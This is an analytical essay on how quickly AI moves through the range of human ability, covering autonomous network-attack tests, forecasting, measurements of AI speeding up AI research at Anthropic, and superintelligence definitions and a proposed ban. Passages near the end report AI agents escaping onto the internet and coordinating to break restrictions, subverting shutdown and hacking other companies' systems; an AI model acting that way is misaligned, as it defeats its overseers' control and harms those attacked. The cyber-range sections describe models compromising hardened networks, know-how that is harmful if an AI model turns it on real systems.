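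In April 2026, Mythos Preview also became the first model to take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. The model completed all of them in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and also succeeded against a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

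AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the network in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive said they had expected the network to last much longer.

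*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports several conditions that helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Even so, the models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

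Data on human performance is limited. AISI's figure of 20 hours for people to complete The Last Ones is an estimate, not a timed result. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its shorter hacking tasks and estimated the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and it has only a few human times for the six longest. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* describes a more direct contest, in which an AI agent beat 90% of the human participants and came second overall. At that point AI was still within the range of human professionals. Zero Energy doesn't establish whether AI has since moved beyond that range, because its results compare models with each other.

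### A task where AI is at human level now

Forecasting is unusual because AI now seems to be at the professional level. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer, a gap far too small to show which team was better. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, thinks the best models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete.

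If AI pulls clearly ahead of professional forecasters in 2027, it will have been level with them for about a year. But it could also stay roughly level for a long time, because some events are close to random and the best possible forecaster may not be much better than a good human one. Nobody can forecast a fair coin at better than 50%, for example, and people and machines would stay nearly equal permanently at any task with a similar limit.

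### Why the times differ

| Task | Reached ordinary human level | Passed the best humans | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | 1987 or earlier (beginner) | 2017 | 30 years or more |
| StarCraft | 1998 (beginner) | No clear date; high professional level in about 2019 | 21 years or more |
| Naming photographs | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person), or after 2022 for everyday objects | 3 years to more than 10 |
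| Olympiad mathematics | No baseline | No clear date; gold-medal standard in 2025 | Unknown |
| Research mathematics | No baseline | 2026, on some open problems | Unknown |
| Forecasting | No clear date | Not yet; level with professionals in 2026 | Unfinished |
| Attacking networks | About 2024 (beginner tasks) | No baseline | Unknown |

Much of the difference in how long machines stayed at human level comes from how widely human skill varies in each task. An untrained person already names most photographs correctly, so a trained one can do only slightly better, whereas a chess champion would beat a beginner practically every time. The rate of progress matters too. A few enthusiasts wrote the chess programs of the 1950s, while companies now spend billions of dollars on general models that improve at mathematics, programming and hacking at the same time.

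The table suggests a trend towards shorter crossings. Some of that is probably real, but the way people design tests exaggerates it. Chess programmers used the same scale for fifty years, and their first programs were at the bottom of it. Testers today drop a test once AI has mastered it, and aim the next one just beyond what current models can do. Because AI starts so close to mastering each new test, the test won't record a crossing as long as the fifty years in chess.

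The table also has gaps. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an online review, found that programs at some tasks had been tested only against experts, not against beginners or average people. Without the date when programs reached the bottom of the human range, nobody can calculate how long they stayed within it. Vinge's remark is therefore best tested on tasks involving board games and photographs, a small and rather odd sample of what people do.

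### Slow progress

Driving is a counterexample. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and no entrant got as far as eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. Two decades later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but an ordinary licensed driver can still drive in far more places and in far worse weather.

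People drive so reliably that it is hard for a machine to reach their level. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death on the road. If an early driverless car killed somebody every 8,000 miles, it would have to become 10,000 times as safe to match human drivers, which is about thirteen doublings. At one doubling a year, it would be worse than people for thirteen years, pass them in the fourteenth, and be twice as safe as they are a year after that.

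This slow approach doesn't count against Vinge, whose remark was about what happens after machines reach human level. But self-driving cars may also be slow to move through the range of human ability, because they match people in one setting at a time, perhaps on dry city streets years before icy mountain roads. Machines can be slow to match people at whole jobs for a similar reason, since a radiologist, for example, does many tasks besides reading scans. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within about five years, and AI Forecast Ledger counts that prediction as a miss.

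### Uneven abilities

Suppose an AI is at one eighth of the human level in one ability, at the human level in a second, and at eight times the human level in a third, and that each ability doubles every year.

| Year | Weakest ability | Middle ability | Strongest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 64 |

When the weakest ability reaches human level, the others are already at 8 and 64 times that level. As in the earlier case of arithmetic and plumbing, there is no year in which the AI is level with people overall, because it is still behind in something until it is ahead in nearly everything else.

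Averaging the three scores doesn't help much. Their geometric mean puts the AI exactly at human level in year 0, although it is far worse than people at one thing and far better at another. That is three years earlier than if every ability has to reach human level.

Unevenness makes the remark more likely to be true but less informative. If the abilities doubled only once every ten years, the weakest would take thirty years to catch up, and the AI would still spend no time as an all-round equal. "Only briefly" would be true however slow progress was. To judge speed, one has to measure how long the mixed period lasts, from the first ability that passes people to the last. In the example it lasts six years, because the strongest ability passed the human level three years before the table begins. In reality it began with arithmetic in the 1940s and is still going on after about eighty years.

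The weakest ability may also improve more slowly than the rest, as driving seems to. If it doubles only every three years, it takes nine years to reach human level, and by then the other two abilities are at 512 and 4,096 times human level. If the weakest ability was driving, the AI could hire a person to drive in the meantime. People would have stopped asking whether the AI was as smart as they were long before the nine years were up.

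## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research, 2025 and 2026

Designing AI matters more to Good's argument than chess, photographs or driving, because a machine that is better than people at designing AI can speed up progress at everything else. Since 2025 several groups have tried to measure how much AI already helps the people who build it, and their work provides some evidence on whether the loop Good described has started.

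People cite four different quantities as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research that AI leads, the speed at which researchers work, and the speed at which AI's abilities grow. These can differ widely. Suppose coding used to take a fifth of a company's researchers' time, and AI now writes all of the code instantly. AI's share of the code is 100%, but the researchers work only 1.25 times as fast. AI leads none of the research, because people still choose every experiment. If experiments, not researchers' time, limit progress, the company's models may improve no faster than before. An intelligence explosion requires the speed at which AI's abilities grow to keep rising.

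### The trial that found a slowdown

In the best-known early measurement, AI made programmers slower. In the first half of 2025 METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon statistic, randomly chose which of their tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports a 20% slowdown, so a job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 120 with it. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

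METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but had to treat the data as unreliable. Some developers no longer wanted to do any of their work without AI, and those whom AI helped most had the most reason not to take part. If AI doubles the speed of ten developers and does nothing for another ten, and eight of the first ten drop out, the trial mostly measures people whom AI doesn't help. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) took the new data as a sign that AI was now speeding developers up.

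The 2025 result is therefore out of date as evidence about AI tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR (2026) made that point in its review of a risk report published in February by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models. METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how badly people answer such questions. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

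### Anthropic's figures for code and research

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90% and said each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

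Engineers now ask for programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a chart they will look at once, because a machine can write the code with little effort. Nobody therefore thinks that Anthropic's models were improving 45 times as fast. The number is still somewhat informative, as Thomas Kwa of METR has argued, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code still needs as much of that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. A much larger rise means either that the other work has shrunk too or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

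Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work with only light human supervision. The estimate was under 1% in February 2026, 1% in March and 26% in August. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work. The figures also don't account for the importance of the work. If the 26% that Claude leads is the least important part, people are still doing nearly all the important research.

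A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is a little under five doublings, or about one a month. Two more doublings would have taken the share past 100% by the end of October, so its growth has to slow. Benjamin Todd, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated the same data more cautiously. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

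### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that, until November 2026, the public's information about AI speeding up AI research came mainly from the AI companies. That month, METR published the results of a visit to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used in each stage of training, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

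METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear measure of success, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

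The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of this index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Mowshowitz concedes that, among publicly available models, a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models could also explain the rise, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Few people had expected so large an effect. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

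AI progress can accelerate without a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two or three times as fast as other models. They could have had this effect even if AI played no part in inventing them.

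METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing used to make a model, did not explain the acceleration it saw at Anthropic. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would now be 1.2 without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

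Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong, but the public has to trust its judgement on the part that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

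METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", meaning hints that it might soon do so, but in October 2026 the company still relied on its staff for this work.

### Just under two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

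- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. From figures in the confidential version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

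The criticism is fair, because with an uncertainty this wide a company can't tell 1.97, which is below its threshold, from 2.03, which is above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

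In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, and a warning is more useful if it comes early. As evidence about the loop, though, the statement is a forecast by people who know a lot about the next model, and it doesn't add a measurement to METR's.

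### Why a tenfold speed-up shrinks

AI can write 90% of a company's code and only double its progress, partly because the work that AI doesn't speed up still takes as long as before. If a research project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them go ten times faster, those 90 hours become 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times as fast.

AI progress also speeds up by less than the researchers' work does. Cotra estimates from the doubling how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. In a simple version of her calculation, half of AI's progress comes from better software and half from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the software half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If researchers and computers matter equally,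 and the computers stay the same, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in the researchers' work. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software progress.

One can run the same calculation forwards, starting with the share of research work that AI makes ten times faster.

| Share of work made ten times faster | Researchers' work | Software progress | Overall progress |
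|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

On these assumptions, a doubling requires AI to speed up almost everything researchers do, including reading, arguing about results and deciding what to try next. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring wouldn't have the same effect, because ten people working together get less done than one person with ten times as long.

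Her own estimate is also about tenfold. She adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about twelvefold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI still needed people for the most important parts of training.

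The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, the same simple calculation implies that researchers work about 2.6 times as fast, which would be unsurprising for people with good tools. If progress is 3 times as fast, the high end, it implies that they work 25 times as fast and do a year's work in about two weeks.

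### TasteVal

If AI has made coding nearly effortless, a research team's progress depends more on which experiments it chooses to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments separately from coding skill. It used eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, a "researcher", either a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, runs the experiment and reports back, and the researcher decides what to do next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip.

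Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, without using AI to design or interpret the experiments, and the best attempt set the human standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then scored the AI models by how much computing each needed to match that standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

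The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

At that pace, AI would take only six months to go from half the best expert's efficiency to double it, which supports Vinge's "only briefly". The models' final scores, however, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. At that rate, the same two doublings would take almost two and a half years.

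Both results can be right, because scores rise steeply at first and then flatten. Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score of 1.00, while a model reaches it in 17 hours and spends the other 23 raising its score to 1.05. The model is 2.35 times as efficient, but its final result is only 5% better. Efficiency matters a lot to a company that is short of computers, since doubling it is like doubling the number of chips available for experiments. It matters less if the next advance depends on a result that nobody has reached with any amount of time or computing.

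Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether thinking can replace experiments, a question that strongly affects the results of the mathematical models. They made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, at a 53% higher cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

The tasks are tidier than real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of both models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same run, and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated runs.

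None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the test can't show whether AI would invent a component with more time or chips.

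TasteVal also gives the researcher its problem, while scientists have to find their own. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. The test measures resemblance to scientists' work as much as quality, because a brilliant proposal that no scientist thought of would score badly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

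Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer only 77% of the time.

### The September warning and its critics

On 28 September 2026 more than twenty researchers warned in a joint paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

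In Stan's summary, the paper argues that AI already writes most of the code at the companies that build it and leads a quickly growing share of their research. Tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 it could complete research projects that now take months. Once AI reached expert level, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and years of progress might then take months or less. The paper expects great benefits, including earlier medical cures. It also warns that people could lose control of AI, and that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

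The early steps concern shares of code and research, which by themselves are weak evidence of how fast models improve. METR's assessment, published five weeks later, supplied some of the missing evidence. The step from millions of AI researchers to years of progress in months is the least certain. It depends on how well the researchers can manage without extra experiments, and on whether r stays above 1 and generation times keep falling.

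The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that nothing so far comes close to a self-sustaining loop. He accepts that AI can improve parts of itself. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. But he calls improving parts under human direction "a radically different achievement" from starting a process that continues without people. He compares starting such a process to building a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the components, but a reaction that works in isolation can fail when the other compounds are present.

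Klainerman is right about the present, and METR's finding that AI still can't handle the most important parts of training supports him. The comparison with a cell is weaker, because half a living cell can't reproduce, while research can already go several times faster when AI has automated most of it. AI can therefore speed up its own development for years before that work is fully automated.

He also asks how a process that optimises for a given goal could produce a new way of thinking, such as the move from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. If AI research needs a change that deep, faster tuning and recombination won't provide it. But the recent acceleration seems to have happened without one. The objection would become important if combinations of known methods began to run out, and the absence of inventions in TasteVal is a reason to watch for that.

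In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) grants that AI systems are starting to build themselves, but doubts that general superintelligence would follow soon after the automation of AI research. He thinks a system gets good at solving problems only if it has a supply of them, and that this supply comes from slow, laborious contact with the real world. AI researchers in a data centre have endless programming problems with answers that a computer can check, but they can't practise running a hospital there.

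Reed's argument allows for an explosion in AI's ability to do AI research, and METR's evidence doesn't contradict Reed's argument, because METR measured well-specified tasks. The rate of progress on those tasks could double while AI's ability to run a hospital improved at the old rate. However, Reed's conclusion depends on how much practice an AI would need, and one that was very good at learning might need much less than current systems do.

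### Steady help or a self-accelerating loop

A doubled pace fits several explanations. Suppose that an index of AI ability used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 20 in the year to October 2026. These are three ways in which it could continue:

| Points gained in the year to | One-off gain | Steady help | Self-accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| October 2027 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
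| October 2028 | 10 | 20 | 80 |

So far there is only the first row. A second year at 20 would count against a one-off gain. A year at 40 would be strong evidence for the loop, unless Anthropic had also greatly increased its computing power or staff, which would make the result much harder to interpret.

Cotra points out that because ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more every year just to keep progress at twice the old rate. If its contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards the old rate. The middle column therefore also describes a feedback loop, but one whose gains only keep up with the rising difficulty.

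An experiment could separate the two without waiting for 2028. A company could give this year's model and last year's model the same computers and the same number of weeks, and ask each to improve on the best methods known when it was released. If this year's model gains more, despite starting from methods that are harder to improve, the loop is speeding up. TasteVal is close to this experiment but gives every model the same starting point, so it shows that newer models are better researchers, but not whether they are improving faster than the work is getting harder.

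The generation times that Ord wants companies to report would also help show whether AI research is accelerating itself, as would figures on how much work AI completes without human direction. A self-accelerating loop should eventually shorten generations and reduce the need for people. If generations stay the same length and researchers keep making the important choices, AI is more likely to be giving steady help.

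The usual benchmarks may not be able to measure acceleration for much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure in public models. A model that already scores 98% on a test can gain at most two more points, so real acceleration could look like a slowdown. METR noted the same problem with the benchmarks Anthropic uses.

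METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She published this on 6 November 2026, so it will be clear by the end of 2027 whether the extrapolation was right.

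## Definitions and limits in company plans and laws, 2023 to 2026

Companies and lawmakers have had to plan before anyone knows whether AI research will keep accelerating. To plan for superintelligence or forbid it, they need a definition that someone can apply to a real system. They also need to act in time, because if AI stays at the human level only briefly, a rule that takes effect a year late may never matter.

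### Levels and pathways

In the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers ranked AI systems by how many people they outperform. The levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman (Fortune, 2024). The middle three correspond to the median, the top tenth and the top hundredth of skilled adults. A superhuman system outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks and can do things no person can, such as decoding people's thoughts. At the time, the researchers thought no general system had passed the first level.

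Suppose 1,000 skilled people and a machine take the same exam. The machine is competent if it beats 500 of the people, expert if it beats 900, a virtuoso if it beats 990 and superhuman if it beats them all. These levels are easy to check, but because they only rank the machine against people, they can show that AI has surpassed people but not by how much.

DeepMind's 2026 report by Genewein and colleagues sets the threshold for superintelligence far above that top level, at the level of tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years. A machine could therefore outperform every individual and still fall far short of the threshold. The report describes four pathways to reaching it: larger models and more data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and large groups of agents.

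A law against recursive self-improvement would close only one of the four. In November 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called such a ban a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The ban might still slow progress a good deal. If METR's guess about how much AI contributed to the recent acceleration at Anthropic is right, progress through the human range that takes twelve months with AI's help would take twenty without it. Deciding what to ban would be difficult, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

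### What the companies mean by the word

OpenAI has used at least three standards. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) described systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". It said that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Matching an organisation of perhaps hundreds of thousands of people is a much higher standard than matching any individual.

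In September 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered a less formal test. He said AI would start to feel like superintelligence when it made scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). Even when people clearly haven't made a discovery, it is almost impossible to show that they couldn't have. For example, AI solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, but mathematicians might have solved them on their own by 2040.

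By April 2026, OpenAI was describing superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them (Tiwari, 2026, *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*). People who have the same AI can always submit its answers unchanged, so the AI can outperform them only if their changes make the results worse. Suppose an AI diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor who uses it gets 94. The AI doesn't meet the standard, because the doctor still improves on its answers. If a better model gets 97, and the doctor sometimes overrules it wrongly and gets 95, the model does meet it. An AI could be well ahead of unaided people for years before it met this standard.

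Meta and Microsoft also use "superintelligence" differently. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that the company meant AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. Under this strict definition, an AI that fell short of humans in even one ability would not qualify. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote a few months later about a "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and mostly work on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A program that was far better than any doctor at diagnosis but useless at everything else might count for Microsoft, but Meta's definition would exclude it, as DeepMind's excludes AlphaFold.

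The companies have also misjudged the timing. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The mathematical results of 2026 were not small, so OpenAI was wrong by about two years despite its inside knowledge, and safeguards due in 2028 would have been late.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This limit is weak because it covers only deployment, and a company can use a new model to design its successor for months before selling the model to anyone. If AI passes through the human range inside a company between two product releases, a rule about deployment won't apply until after that has happened.

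### The 2025 statement and the 2026 bill

In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the call for a prohibition.

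In September 2026, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar announced a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

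The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind. Work on advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The wording has varied. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill on 3 September. Three weeks later, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it covered a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Using "match" instead of "exceeds" would extend the ban to human-level AI.

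| Definition | Compared with | Margin required | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI*, top level | All humans | Any | A wide range |
| Meta, 2025 | Human intelligence | Any | Every respect |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Significant | Essentially all |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | The smartest humans using AI | Any | Not specified |
| The bill, in the sponsors' summary | Humans, not specified further | None, since matching is enough | A broad range |
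| The bill, as Cappelletti reported it | Humans, not specified further | Any | Not specified |

The best models of late 2026 plausibly already meet the definition in the sponsors' summary. They do mathematics at a level few people reach, forecast about as well as professionals and write working software. If "human" means an ordinary adult, the models are illegal because they match or exceed people on a broad range of tasks. They may be legal if it means the best person in each field, since the best scientists still choose better research questions. A court would have to decide which humans the legislators meant, which is also where Bostrom's definition differs from the others.

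The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has them. Some of the evidence is in an announcement from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It mentions a ban on systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" and describes AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacking into other companies' systems. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

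The sponsors could accept the objection and treat it as the reason for the bill, since they think AI is already escaping control. Their summary also gives the agency the milder option of supervising the removal of a dangerous ability, such as unauthorised hacking. But a model that can find a weakness to repair it can usually exploit it too. Removing the ability altogether would also remove its defensive use, so in practice the regulator might have to judge how models behave rather than what they can do.

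The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and unilateral. The signatories of the 2025 statement called instead for a ban that could be lifted under certain conditions. The bill's sponsors partly address his objection to a unilateral ban by making international agreements a goal of US policy, but American companies would have to stop before any other country had agreed to.

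The case for a low threshold depends on how quickly AI crosses the human range. If the crossing takes six months and the law bans only machines far beyond people, such a machine may exist before inspections begin. Officials would then have to destroy something much more capable than they are. Starting the ban at "match" leaves some margin. But if the crossing takes thirty years, that ban would forbid, for decades, machines that could do useful work without being able to overpower anyone.

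### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit on 30 November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it could pass each threshold.

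Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would stop progress whenever they didn't. However, it is a fair description of the current proposal, which doesn't yet give a number that a company could exceed.

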